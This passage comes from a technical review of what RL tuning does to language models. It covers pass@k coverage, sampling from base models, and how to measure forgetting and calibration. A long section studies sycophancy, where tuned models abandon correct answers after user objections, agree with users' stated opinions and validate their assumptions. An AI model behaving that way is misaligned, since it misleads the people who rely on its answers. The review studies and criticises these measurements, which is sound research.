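|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B and DAPO | 55.0 | 69.7 | 96.0 | 82.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B and *SimpleRL-Zoo* | 68.3 | 80.3 | 94.0 | 93.3 |

DAPO's deployed score rose 14.7 points while its coverage fell 13.3 points, or 40 questions. Li and colleagues ran the same test on GSM8K. In each of the four comparisons, between 11 and 68 questions changed from wrong to right, and the base model had solved all of them at least once in its 200 tries. Between 6 and 24 changed from right to wrong.

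Those new correct answers are weaker evidence against new abilities than they seem. The 32B base model already solved 288 of the 300 DART-Math questions at least once, so DAPO could have shown something new on only 12. For the other base model, that number was 18. A fair test of whether RL can add abilities needs questions that the base model rarely or never solves.

The fall in DAPO's coverage is harder to dismiss. When Li and colleagues doubled the budget to 400 tries on 150 questions, DAPO stayed at 85.3% while the base model rose from 95.3% to 96.0%. DAPO may have lost the ability to solve these questions, or it may always write some kinds of answer in a form the grader rejects, in which case more tries wouldn't help either. The matched answer formats make the second explanation less likely, and reading the failed outputs would show whether it is correct. The *SimpleRL-Zoo* model lost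 only two questions, which is well within chance.

Prompt format also explains part of the rise in deployed scores. Li and colleagues looked at questions that the base model could solve but didn't answer correctly by default. The RL-tuned model answered 46.4% of these correctly on GSM8K and 28.2% on DART-Math with its own prompt format, compared with 19.2% and 14.1% with the base model's. So more than half of the improvement on GSM8K, and half on DART-Math, depended on the tuned model's format.

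Another comparison used four models from one OLMo family on 150 DART-Math questions, with 64 tries each:

| Model | Deployed score (%) | Coverage (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 12.7 | 74.0 |
| RL on mathematics only | 25.3 | 60.7 |
| SFT on reasoning examples | 62.0 | 82.0 |
| Full instruction tuning (SFT and RLHF) | 67.3 | 85.3 |

RL alone doubled the deployed score but lowered coverage by 13 points, while both models with SFT improved on both measures. So if a model had SFT before RL, higher coverage than its base is poor evidence that RL expanded what the model could do.

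### Where coverage rose

Standard RL has trouble learning from problems that the model never solves. Under GRPO, if every answer in a group is wrong, each reward equals the group's average, so no answer becomes more or less probable. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 tries has a 0.8% chance of solving it at least once in a group of eight answers. The model will usually learn nothing from such a problem, but training on easier problems that need the same method may still help.

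Cheng and colleagues applied RL to Qwen3-14B-Base using 48,000 mathematics problems and gave the base and RL-tuned models up to 1,024 tries. In mathematics, RL usually raised accuracy and lowered coverage, in agreement with Yue and colleagues. But on BoxNet, a planning task outside the training data, accuracy rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and coverage from 34.0% to 51.0%. Gemma-3-12B-IT, an instruction-tuned model given the same RL data, also gained coverage on BoxNet, although its accuracy fell. Training on mathematics and code instead of mathematics alone reversed the direction of RL's effect on Qwen's coverage on a programming benchmark.

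Cheng and colleagues explain this by treating problem solving as choosing a strategy and then carrying it out. RL makes strategies that earned rewards in training more likely, both on the training problems and on similar ones. If a new problem needs a strategy that RL made rarer, the model may stop solving it within the allowed number of tries. If it needs a very rare strategy that RL made more common, coverage rises. For example, suppose the right strategy always works, and RL raises its probability from 0.01% to 1%. The chance of at least one success in 1,024 tries then rises from about 10% to almost 100%, so coverage grows even though the base model already had the strategy.

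They also looked for strategies that the base model didn't use. For each of 240 questions, a language model grouped 16 solutions from each model by their main idea. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after RL, but 12.7% of the RL-tuned model's solutions used a strategy that was absent from the base model's 16. For one programming problem, all 16 of the base model's solutions compared pairs of positions directly, while 11 of the RL-tuned model's solutions used binary search. However, 16 samples are too few to show that a strategy is new. If the base model used a strategy 5% of the time, there would still be a 44% chance that none of its 16 solutions used it.

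Tools may give RL more room to expand coverage. To find the nationality of a film's director, an agent has to search for the director's name before it can search for the nationality, and no number of single searches can replace those two steps. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, therefore measure pass@(k,T), the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds when each try allows up to T rounds of tool use. They trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which they call the base model, on the same 200 problems with RL or SFT. They then counted how many of 100 questions of each type the models solved within 64 tries:

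| Questions solved | Starting model | SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no tool | 84 | 89 | 84 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 85 | 86 |
| Second search depends on the first | 77 | 73 | 81 |

On the dependent searches, the RL-tuned model was slightly behind with one try (33.5% against 36.3%) and ahead after about four, the reverse of the usual pattern. Zhai and colleagues conclude that RL added abilities that the starting model lacked at any budget, but the evidence is too weak to support this. The RL-tuned model gained five questions and lost one, and a split at least that uneven would occur 22% of the time if gains and losses were equally likely. On the mathematics questions, which were not part of the training, it gained three and lost three, so the set of solved questions can change without any change in ability. A question that the starting model solves 2% of the time also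 has a 27% chance of going unsolved in 64 tries. The evidence for a difference between RL and SFT is stronger. The RL-tuned model solved nine dependent-search questions that the SFT model missed, and the SFT model solved only one that the RL-tuned model missed, though each method had a single main training run.

Their own analysis also suggests that RL did not teach the agent new strategies. They describe RL as shifting probability among search strategies the starting model already used, towards those that more often led to a correct answer.

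Other studies have changed the training itself. ProRL (2025) reported that prolonged, carefully controlled RL can expand coverage, but as Matsutani and colleagues note, it started from a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, so it doesn't test RL on a base model. Longer training doesn't always help, since coverage fell steadily over Yue and colleagues' 450 steps. *Flat-RLVR* (Kim, Lee and Yoon, 2026) reports higher pass@256 without a loss of accuracy from an objective that favors solutions whose reward changes little when the weights change slightly. This result and that of *When Correct Solutions Repeat*, where extra credit for rare correct solutions helped at 256 tries, suggest that whether RL reduces coverage depends on the method.

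The largest reported increase came from combining RL with distillation from a stronger model, so it doesn't show what RL can do alone. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave a model 256 tries per problem to find those it solved rarely or never. They fine-tuned the model on the stronger model's solutions to 20 of these and then applied RL, repeating the cycle three times. Across five models, average pass@256 rose by 9.8 points, compared with a 0.5-point fall under ordinary RL.

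The starting scores are also suspiciously low. An 8B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored 15.2% on MATH-500 with one try and 78.2% with 256 tries. In Hochlehnert and colleagues' evaluation harness, a much smaller model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored 84.9% with one try. An unsuitable template or a short output limit probably lowered the 8B model's score, and some of the "new" solutions may appear because the model learned to finish its answers in the expected form.

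### Better sampling without training

Pass@k uses the answer key to find a correct answer among many, so a high score doesn't mean anyone could get that answer from the base model in practice. A stricter test is to improve how we sample from the base model, without training it or using the key, and see whether it matches the RL-tuned model when each gives one answer per question.

*Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) did this with power sampling, the method mentioned earlier, which raises the probability of each complete answer to a power and rescales the results. Lowering the temperature does something similar to each token separately, but the effect can be quite different. Suppose a solution can begin with A, which has a probability of 0.6 and leads to six endings at 0.1 each, or with B, which has a probability of 0.4 and leads to only one ending. A temperature of 0.5 squares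 the probabilities of the first token and chooses A 69% of the time. Power sampling with a power of 2 squares the probabilities of the complete answers, which gives A a total of 0.06 and B 0.16, so it chooses B 73% of the time. Power sampling can therefore avoid a likely first step that leads only to individually unlikely answers.

Computing the probabilities of all complete answers is impossible in practice, so Karan and Du use Markov chain Monte Carlo, a standard technique that proposes changes to a draft and accepts or rejects them according to their probabilities. They report that this matched a leading RL method on single answers and sometimes beat it. Zhang and colleagues' weaker results on AIME don't necessarily conflict with this, because the base model's most probable complete solutions may usually be correct on moderately hard problems but not on very hard ones.

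Where power sampling matches RL, it is better evidence than pass@k that the base model already had the ability, because it needs no answer key. RL is still useful since it requires extra computation only once, during training, while power sampling requires it for every question.

### What "already in the base model" can mean

A language model gives every possible text some probability, however small, so with enough tries it would eventually write a correct solution to any problem that has one. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even choosing tokens completely at random would do so. Zhai and colleagues define a model's abilities as the problems it can solve at least once with unlimited tries. Taken literally, this definition gives every model every ability, so training could never add one. In practice, top-p sampling sets the probability of unlikely tokens to exactly zero, which makes some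 solutions impossible, but then a model's abilities would depend on a decoding setting.

A claim that the base model "can already" solve a problem should state how many tries the model was allowed. A model that fails all 200 tries could still have a success rate as high as about 1.5%, and one that fails all 1,024 could have a rate of about 0.3%. Allowing more tries can only increase the number of problems the base model solves, so a problem that seems to show a new ability at 64 tries may turn out to be one the base model can solve within 10,000.

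Whether a rare correct answer is useful also depends on whether the user can identify it. A programmer with good unit tests can run a base model 1,000 times and keep the one program that works, so a success rate of 0.1% is useful. Someone asking a medical question can't use one right answer among 999 wrong ones if they can't tell which it is. If RL makes the right answer appear nine times out of ten, that person can do something they couldn't do before, even though the question may already have been within the base model's coverage at 1,000 tries.

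## How can a base model be tested for traits such as sycophancy?

Unlike the square root of 144, the answer to "Is my poem any good?" depends on who is answering. A base model has no fixed speaker, because it continues documents by all kinds of authors. If the prompt reads like a letter from a campaign worker, the model predicts a campaign worker's opinions. Post-training teaches a model to write mostly as one character, a helpful assistant. A test that finds the tuned model more sycophantic may therefore be comparing that assistant with a character implied by the base model's prompt.

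Suppose a user writes, "I think Sydney is the capital of Australia. Am I right?" An evaluator can present this to a base model in at least three ways:

| Form | What surrounds the question | What is likely to follow |
|---|---|---|
| Bare text | Nothing | More of the same person's post, or a stranger's reply |
| Transcript | Labels such as "User:" and "Assistant:" | What assistants say in the transcripts and stories the model has read |
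| Chat template | Special markers, perhaps with a system message | An assistant's reply if pretraining included such markers, otherwise hard to predict |

The same base model might write a stranger on a forum who bluntly corrects a mistake, or an assistant in a customer-service transcript who goes along with it.

A base model can also agree with the person described in a prompt without flattering them, because it may be predicting what that person would write. If a prompt describes a committed conservative and then shows a survey question followed by a blank, the conservative probably filled in the blank, so a conservative answer is a good prediction.

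In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested the OLMo-2-7B base model by putting a claim about the answer above a multiple-choice question and measuring how much the claim changed the model's probabilities. In plain text, a claim from the user had more influence than one from a professor, but the professor's had more when they added "User:" and "Assistant:" labels.

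### The dispute over base models

*Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez, Ringer et al., 2022) tested Anthropic's models after different amounts of RLHF, including none. Each question began with a short biography in which a user stated an opinion, then asked whether the model agreed with a related claim and offered two options. The prompt was a transcript in which the assistant's reply began "I believe the best answer is". Larger models tended to choose the option that matched the user's opinion, even without RLHF, and RLHF made little difference.

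In 2023, the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist asked OpenAI's models the same questions about language research. As Yao and colleagues recount, the base models were not sycophantic, or only very slightly. The largest, davinci, gave the answer that agreed with the user an average probability of 53.7%, where 50% means no tendency, and larger base models were no more sycophantic than smaller ones. The later text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 clearly favoured the user's opinion. But text-davinci-002 was not trained with RL, so its result isn't evidence that RL causes sycophancy.

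Several differences between the two tests could have explained the disagreement. Perez and colleagues counted how often the agreeing option had the higher probability, whereas nostalgebraist averaged that option's probability, but nostalgebraist calculated both measures and got similar results. The two can differ widely in principle, since a model that gave the agreeing option 55% every time would score 100% on the first and 55% on the second. The prompts also ended differently. Adding "I believe the best answer is" raised davinci's score to 56.7% and lowered that of a newer base model, davinci-002, from 53.5% to 52.6%. Some readers wondered whether Anthropic's models without RLHF had already had other training to act as an assistant, but Ethan Perez said they hadn't.

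That leaves differences between the models themselves, probably in their pretraining data. Yao and colleagues note that Google's PaLM base models also agreed with users once they had 62 billion parameters or more. Recent open models agree more than OpenAI's did. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) gave the opinion questions from Perez and colleagues to three base models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The models answered in free text, and GPT-4o-mini judged which side each answer took. Among answers that took a clear position, 71% to 72% agreed with the user. Pretraining data now contains far more conversations with AI assistants than it did in 2020, so these models may have learned a more definite pattern for how an assistant replies. This is a guess, because the test also differed from the earlier ones.

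### Claims in the question and objections afterwards

Part of the disagreement comes from using "sycophancy" for two behaviors. A model may give weight to a claim in the question, such as "I think the answer is B". It may also give up an answer it has already stated when the user objects. Yao and colleagues measured both in 13 checkpoints from five lines of open models, using four multiple-choice tests.

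For claims in the question, they separated a claim's influence from how firmly the model held its answer. Let p₀ be the model's probabilities without the claim and p its probabilities with it, a the model's own answer and x the answer the claim names. Then

gap₀ = log p₀(a) − log p₀(x),

gap = log p(a) − log p(x),

push = gap₀ − gap.

The model can switch to x only if the push is at least as large as gap₀. Suppose a base model gives its own answer a probability of 60% and the suggested one 20%, and the claim changes these to 35% and 45%. Here gap₀ is 1.10 and the push is 1.35, so the model switches. For a tuned model that starts at 96% and 1%, gap₀ is 4.56. The same push leaves its own answer about 25 times as likely as the suggested one. Counting switches would make the tuned model look much less sycophantic, although the claim influenced both equally.

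Post-training made the models' lead for their preferred answer 2 to 20 times as large. The tuned models switched answers less often than their base models but were no less influenced. *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) compared base and instruction-tuned models from six families in one fixed question format. According to Yao and colleagues, it reached a similar conclusion, that instruction tuning mainly made the models firmer.

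Some sources also influenced the base models more than others, in mostly the same order as for the tuned models. Yao and colleagues compared pairs of statements, such as a professor's claim and one from a stranger who is usually wrong. In 196 of 200 cases, the same statement had more influence on both the base and released models. Some of this influence has little to do with deference. The sentence "One of the listed options is B" does not endorse B, but it had between half and all of the effect of a professor saying that the answer was B. Any test that names an option needs a control like this, because a model may become more likely to repeat a letter just from having read it.

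Objecting after the model had answered gave a different result. Yao and colleagues put every model in a chat template, let it answer, and replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." They divided the questions into fifths by how firmly the model held its answer. The three base models that could do the test abandoned at most 20% of their correct answers in nearly every fifth. The released models abandoned more than half of the correct answers they held least firmly and 6% to 52% of those they held most firmly. The fourth base model, OLMo-2, stopped answering with a letter after the objection, so its results could not be counted.

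However, a base model can keep its answer without being confident in it, because base models often repeat patterns from earlier in the text, which here included the model's own answer letter. When the objection named another option, Llama-3.1's base model switched to it about half the time, however firmly it had held its first answer. Copying one of the two letters in the conversation would produce much the same result. Having the models answer in words instead of letters would help to separate copying from resistance to the user.

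### Three studies, three ways of prompting the base model

Yang and colleagues also tested how models respond to objections, and their base models did worse than the tuned ones. They asked mathematical and medical questions, then claimed that a wrong answer was right, sometimes with an invented expert or citation. Llama-3.1's base model changed a correct answer to a wrong one in 59.0% of these tests. Tülu 3, trained from that model, did so in 50.9% after SFT and 45.7% after all its training. Yao and colleagues found the opposite in their test with a named alternative answer. The post-trained models switched on 61% to 100% of the questions they had first answered correctly, while Llama's base model switched on about half.

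The prompts may explain part of this conflict. Yang and colleagues presented the objection to tuned models in their chat template, but gave base models a plain transcript ending with the label "Revised Answer:". In most documents, a revised answer differs from the original, so this label strongly encourages a change. The studies also used different questions, and Yang and colleagues included tests in which the false claim came before the question. Rerunning the base models with the label "Answer:" would show how much the wording contributed.

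Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, used identical prompts for base and instruction-tuned models from five families. The prompts contained misleading cues, including a user's suggestion, wrong solved examples and a fake earlier reply from the assistant. The researchers counted the cases in which a model was right without the cue and chose the suggested wrong answer with it:

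| Model family | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11 | about 5,950 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 62 | about 5,220 |
| Mistral-7B | 95 | about 5,630 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 280 | about 7,150 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5,580 | about 3,680 |

They conclude that post-training largely creates this susceptibility. But identical prompts may not convey the task equally well to both models. The results are also counts, not rates, so a base model that rarely gives the right answer in a chat template could have a low count simply because it has few correct answers to lose.

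The scoring could have made this worse. Gupta and colleagues took the model's answer to be whichever letter from A to P was most probable at the start of its reply. If a base model was about to write "I think", this method would record I as its answer, treat the question as one the model couldn't answer, and leave it out. Dividing each count by the number of questions the model got right without a cue would make the comparison much more informative.

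Their measurements inside the models are less exposed to this problem. The researchers tested whether the base model's internal activity could be used to distinguish cases where the tuned model had followed a cue from cases where it had resisted. In the four families other than Qwen, the signal was weak for most cues but clearer for a user's suggestion. This fits Yao and colleagues' finding that base models already respond to claims in the question.

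Qwen's base model is the most important exception for RL research because so many experiments start from Qwen. Its developers used earlier instruction-tuned models to filter its pretraining data and write some of it. Gupta and colleagues suggest that this may have made the base model behave more like a tuned one, although comparing checkpoints can't test this.

### Unusable answers

Base models often give no usable answer, and how researchers count these cases can determine the result. Suppose they give 1,000 prompts to a base model and its tuned version. The base model answers 500, of which 260 are sycophantic. The tuned model answers 980, of which 600 are sycophantic.

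| Sycophantic answers | Base | Tuned | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| As a share of valid answers | 52% | 61% | 9 |
| As a share of all prompts | 26% | 60% | 34 |

The second row wrongly counts every failure to answer as resistance to the user. The rate in the first row holds for the full set of prompts only if the base model would have behaved similarly on the ones it failed to answer, which is unknown. If all 500 missing answers had been sycophantic, the base model's rate would have been 76%. A paper should give the number of valid answers and both rates. It should also compare the models on the prompts that both answered, because the base model may have failed mainly on certain kinds of question.

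Yang and colleagues had this problem with ELEPHANT, a test of how models respond to people asking for personal advice. GPT-4o judged whether each response validated the person's feelings, avoided direct advice or accepted the person's assumptions. Many of the base models' responses rambled or repeated themselves. When the researchers kept only the coherent and relevant ones, the base models retained between 15% and 48% of their responses, depending on the model and type of question, while most tuned models kept over 90%. For OLMo 3 7B on open-ended advice questions, this changed the results considerably:

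| Responses (%) | Base | After SFT | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validates feelings, all responses | 26.4 | 83.9 | +57.5 |
| Validates feelings, coherent responses | 47.1 | 84.1 | +37.0 |
| Accepts assumptions, all responses | 85.8 | 89.5 | +3.7 |
| Accepts assumptions, coherent responses | 93.9 | 90.1 | −3.8 |

The rise in validation is large either way. Whether SFT made the model more willing to accept people's assumptions depends entirely on the filter.

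Using a language model as the judge introduces another bias. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng et al., 2023) found that such judges can prefer a longer answer even when the extra text adds nothing. Tuned models usually write more fluently than base models, and often at greater length, so a judge that rewards fluency or length would tend to favour them on a test of quality.

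A tuned model can score as more sycophantic than a base model just because its responses are longer, even if the judge makes no mistakes. Suppose each sentence of advice has a 5% chance of validating the reader's feelings. A response of four sentences then has a 19% chance of containing some validation, and one of 20 sentences has a 64% chance. Researchers can check for this by comparing responses of similar length. They should also have people label a sample from each model without knowing which model wrote it, since a judge may be accurate on tidy answers but poor on messy ones. Yao and colleagues avoided judges by reading the probabilities of lettered options, but this method tests only multiple-choice answers.

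### Political and social opinions

Opinion surveys have no correct answers, so researchers compare a model's answers with people's. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) used 1,498 questions from Pew Research Center surveys of Americans. They tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs and recorded the probability each model gave to each option. They measured how much these probabilities differed from the answers of the whole survey population and of 60 groups within it.

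Their measure takes account of the order of the options, so "a fair amount" is closer to "a great deal" than "not at all" is. It uses the Wasserstein distance, the smallest amount of probability, multiplied by the number of steps it has to move, that would turn one set of answers into the other. With N options,

alignment = 1 − distance/(N − 1).

If everyone in a group answers "a great deal" on a four-point scale, a model that always chooses the next option scores 1 − 1/3, or 0.67, and a model that always chooses the last option scores 0.

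Santurkar and colleagues found a shift in which groups the models matched best, from moderate people with lower incomes for the base models to liberal, educated and wealthy people for OpenAI's tuned models. The scores for two models with 175 billion parameters show what this means:

| Alignment with | davinci (base) | text-davinci-003 (RLHF) |
|---|---|---|
| Conservatives | 0.773 | 0.683 |
| Moderates | 0.792 | 0.705 |
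| Liberals | 0.774 | 0.721 |

The tuned model moved away from all three groups, but less from liberals. It typically gave more than 99% of its probability to one option, while people within each group disagree. Santurkar and colleagues found that its answers were closer to the most common answers of liberals and moderates than to the full range of their views. As in the earlier studies of these models, RLHF may not have caused all of the change, because davinci was not text-davinci-003's direct parent.

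A high alignment score doesn't show that a base model holds representative opinions. Suppose people's answers to a four-option question divide 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. A model that gives every option 25%, perhaps because it didn't understand the question, scores 0.83, while one that always gives the most popular answer scores only 0.67. The smallest OpenAI base model, ada, scored higher than the eight other models with every political group, from very conservative to very liberal. When Santurkar and colleagues told the models which group to imitate, most came closer to that group's answers, but ada didn't. Both results would make sense if ada's answers depended little on the content of the questions. Researchers can test this by replacing the survey questions with meaningless ones and checking whether the answer probabilities change.

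Multiple choice also forces a model to give an opinion it might not otherwise offer. Developers often train assistants to avoid taking sides on contentious issues, yet the tuned models in this study chose the refusal option as little as 1% to 2% of the time. Santurkar and colleagues acknowledge that the opinions they measured may not appear in ordinary conversation. Röttger and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, tested this with a popular political questionnaire. Models gave substantively different answers when the prompt didn't force them to pick an option, and different answers again when they could write freely. Their answers also depended on how the prompt forced a choice.

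A forced choice makes scores easier to compare with a base model's, but it may measure something neither model would normally express. Free answers are closer to real use, but they bring back the problems of unusable answers and biased judges. Using both formats on the same topics shows whether the conclusion depends on the format.

### Giving the base model a speaker

The simplest remedy is to give both models the same transcript with "User:" and "Assistant:" labels. The labels show the base model who is speaking, but not what kind of assistant it is. The transcript also differs from the template the tuned model was trained on, so some of that model's trained behaviors may weaken.

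A few examples of an assistant answering questions can define the character better. URIAL, a method published in 2023, uses a short description of the assistant and a few fixed example exchanges. Such examples should greatly reduce unusable answers, but they also influence the trait under test. If the assistant in the examples praises every user, the base model will probably do the same. The examples need to show the assistant agreeing with correct users and disagreeing with mistaken ones, and researchers should try several sets. The tuned model should get the same examples in at least one condition.

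Another approach is to vary the speaker. Santurkar and colleagues specified a group through an answer to an earlier survey question, a short biography, or an instruction to pretend. Researchers could test sycophancy similarly by having the model play a blunt editor, a sales assistant and an anonymous forum user, and asking each character the same questions. If a base model's rate of agreement ranges from 30% to 80% across these characters, its average is weak evidence about the model. A range of 70% to 80% after RL would be better evidence of a trait that persists across speakers.

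The most informative basic design crosses both models with both prompts. Suppose this gives the following results:

| Sycophantic answers (%) | Transcript | Chat template |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50 | 55 |
| Tuned model | 60 | 80 |

Many studies would test the base model with the transcript and the tuned model with its template, and report a 30-point difference in sycophancy. In the table, the change in weights adds 10 points with the transcript and 25 with the template, so the tuned model's extra sycophancy appears mostly when the template elicits the assistant character. Measuring both differences requires no new training.

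Yao and colleagues ran every checkpoint with and without the template. They conclude that the template neither creates nor removes the behavior they measured for claims in the question. That fits the broad pattern, but some details changed. The template altered the influence of individual claims on base models by up to 1.3 units of log-odds, which is not small given that the strongest and weakest claims differed by only one or two units. Mistral's tuned model also favored its preferred answer by 5 to 8 units in plain text and by 14 to 16 in its template, so much of its firmness depended on the format.

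A brief round of SFT on neutral conversations can also turn a base model into a usable assistant. The resulting model is a good control for RL because it has learned to act as an assistant without training on rewards. But researchers have to choose the conversations carefully, since SFT can itself teach sycophancy. If the developers released the SFT model they started RL from, researchers can use that instead, and can test it and the RL-tuned model with the same chat template.

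Yang and colleagues' results allow this comparison for OLMo 3 7B and Tülu 3 8B, stage by stage:

| Sycophancy (%) | Base | SFT | DPO | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinions, OLMo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Opinions, Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| Abandoned correct answers, OLMo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| Abandoned correct answers, Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Personal advice, OLMo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
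| Personal advice, Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

The speaker problem affects the first column much more than the others. Yang and colleagues conclude that pretraining and SFT establish most of the sycophancy, because the SFT models reached at least 85% of the final models' scores in every comparison. On the opinion test, however, a model with no tendency to agree would score 50%, so sycophancy should be measured from there. Measured that way, OLMo 3 had only 68% of its final sycophancy after SFT.

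These models learned from preferences through DPO, not RLHF, so the results can't show whether RLHF increases sycophancy. The paper's title is therefore too broad in implying that human preferences aren't to blame. OLMo 3 became 11.7 points more likely to agree with users' opinions during RLVR, the largest increase in the table at any stage after SFT. Tülu 3 gained only 1.5 points at the same stage, and each family had only one released training run. Repeating OLMo 3's RL stage from the same DPO checkpoint would show whether RLVR reliably has this effect.

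## What does RL tuning make worse, and do benchmarks show it?

RL can damage anything the reward doesn't measure. If only correct answers earn a reward, the model gains nothing by admitting that it doesn't know or by finding a second way to solve a problem. Most accuracy benchmarks score answers the same way, so they can miss this damage. Tu and colleagues call these side effects the "RLVR tax", which includes fewer refusals, poorer calibration, weaker instruction following, and long reasoning traces that expose more private information. They add that the tax is neither inevitable nor unique to RLVR.

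As earlier sections described, RL tuning can reduce coverage and increase sycophancy. Researchers have also reported that tuned models lose abilities, become less well calibrated and produce less varied outputs. These three effects are easy to mismeasure.

### Forgotten abilities

Ouyang and colleagues called the loss of other abilities during RLHF an "alignment tax". Their first RLHF models did worse than GPT-3 on several public tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. They reduced the tax by mixing ordinary next-token training on pretraining text into the RL stage. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a review of RLHF, describes the reduction as substantial.

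A year later, OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) showed no tax in average exam scores. On the multiple-choice parts of a set of exams, the base model averaged 73.7% and the RLHF model 74.0%. OpenAI concluded that post-training had not substantially changed the model's capability. But scores on individual exams moved in both directions, and an average can stay the same while many answers change. If a model gets 700 of 1,000 questions right before tuning, and afterward gets 80 of those wrong and 80 others right, it still scores 70%.

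Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, therefore counted the two kinds of change separately. They argue that remembering one US president doesn't make up for forgetting another. Forgetting, F, is the share of questions that a model answers correctly before training and wrongly afterwards. Backward transfer, BT, is the share that changes from wrong to right. The change in accuracy is BT − F.

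Lucky guesses complicate the count, because a model that guesses correctly once may guess wrongly the next time. For a test with k options per question, and accuracies a before training and b after it, Harmon and colleagues subtract

F_chance = (1 − a)/(k − 1) × (1 − b).

The first part estimates the share of questions that the model originally got right by luck, and the second is its overall error rate after training. This correction is too small for a fairly accurate model. Suppose a model scores 80% on a four-option test both before and after training, and its knowledge doesn't change. If it guesses at random whenever it doesn't know, it knows about 73% of the answers and guesses the other 27%. A guess is right the first time and wrong the second with probability 1/4 × 3/4, so about 5% of all questions will look forgotten. The formula removes only 1.3% because it uses the overall error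 rate of 20%. The model will mostly have to guess again on the questions it guessed before, and its error rate on those is 75%. Running the starting model twice and counting the changed answers would be a better correction.

Harmon and colleagues tested almost 30 combinations of model and training on 12 benchmarks and found low to moderate forgetting in most cases, even though their corrected estimates of forgetting are probably still too high. Models that started reasoning training from a base model gained a lot in mathematics and logic. They forgot the most on questions about culture and, to a lesser degree, general knowledge. The study doesn't separate RL from SFT, so it can't show that RL caused these losses. One of its few clear RL cases is Intellect-2, whose developers applied RL to an already tuned model. Intellect-2 forgot little and gained little, perhaps because the training hardly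 changed it.

Some of the apparent forgetting was probably a formatting problem. Models trained to reason about code sometimes put their answer inside a Python program, or answered with a number when the question asked for the letter of an option. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, which was trained with RL, seemed to forget a great deal in many subjects. The researchers read its outputs and found that it often ignored the prompt and sometimes wrote random text in several languages. These failures make the model less useful, but they don't show that it lost the facts.

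### Why RL may forget less than SFT

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) ran a controlled comparison of RL and SFT. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, using the same prompts for both methods, and tested it on six unrelated benchmarks, including MMLU and a programming test. A single SFT run might forget little only because it learned little, so they trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method achieved between the new task and the unrelated benchmarks. Benchmark scores hardly moved as the model improved on the new task with RL, but fell substantially with SFT, most of all after training on mathematics.

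Shenfeld and colleagues explain this with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) log(p(y)/q(y)).

Suppose the starting model gives one correct answer 30% of the time, a differently worded correct answer 10% of the time, and wrong answers 60% of the time. RL rewards both correct answers equally. If it eliminates the wrong answers and keeps the correct ones in the same proportion, their probabilities become 75% and 25%, and the new model's divergence from the starting model is log 2.5, or 0.92. If the SFT examples contain only the second wording, SFT pushes that answer towards 100%, where the divergence is log 10, or 2.30. Both methods make the model always answer correctly, but SFT changes it much more. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under simplifying conditions, a basic form of RL converges to the fully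 correct solution with the smallest such divergence from the starting model.

They also found that divergence on the new task predicted forgetting on the old ones. It explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-classification experiment and 71% in the language models. (The best predictor was KL(old‖new). The proof concerns KL(new‖old), which predicted forgetting almost as well in the small experiment.) The correlation could have another cause, so they tested it by changing the SFT examples. In the image experiment, they calculated the correct labels that would move the model least, and SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than RL. SFT on outputs from an RL-tuned model did about as well as RL. This is good evidence that forgetting depends mainly on how far training moves the model, and that RL's advantage comes from training on the model's own outputs.

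The language models in this study were already instruction-tuned, so the results show how RL affects an assistant. The closest evidence for RL on a base model is the earlier result from *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, in which RL alone preserved scores outside mathematics and SFT lowered them. Neither study tested a long commercial training run. The released models that Hu and colleagues surveyed lost about 3 points on average outside their training areas, so low forgetting in a controlled experiment doesn't guarantee low forgetting in a particular model.

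### Calibration and how to measure it

A model is well calibrated if it is right about 70% of the time when its confidence is 70%. To calculate the expected calibration error (ECE), researchers sort the answers into groups with similar confidence, find the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps:

ECE = Σ (n_g/N) × |accuracy_g − confidence_g|,

where n_g is the number of answers in group g and N is the total.

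Suppose a model gives 60 answers with 90% confidence and gets 45 of them right, which is 75%. It gives another 40 answers with 60% confidence and gets 24 right, which is 60%. The gaps are 0.15 and 0, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09. But a low ECE doesn't make confidence useful. This model got 69 of 100 answers right, so if it had claimed 69% confidence every time, its ECE would have been zero, and users couldn't have used its confidence to decide which answers to trust.

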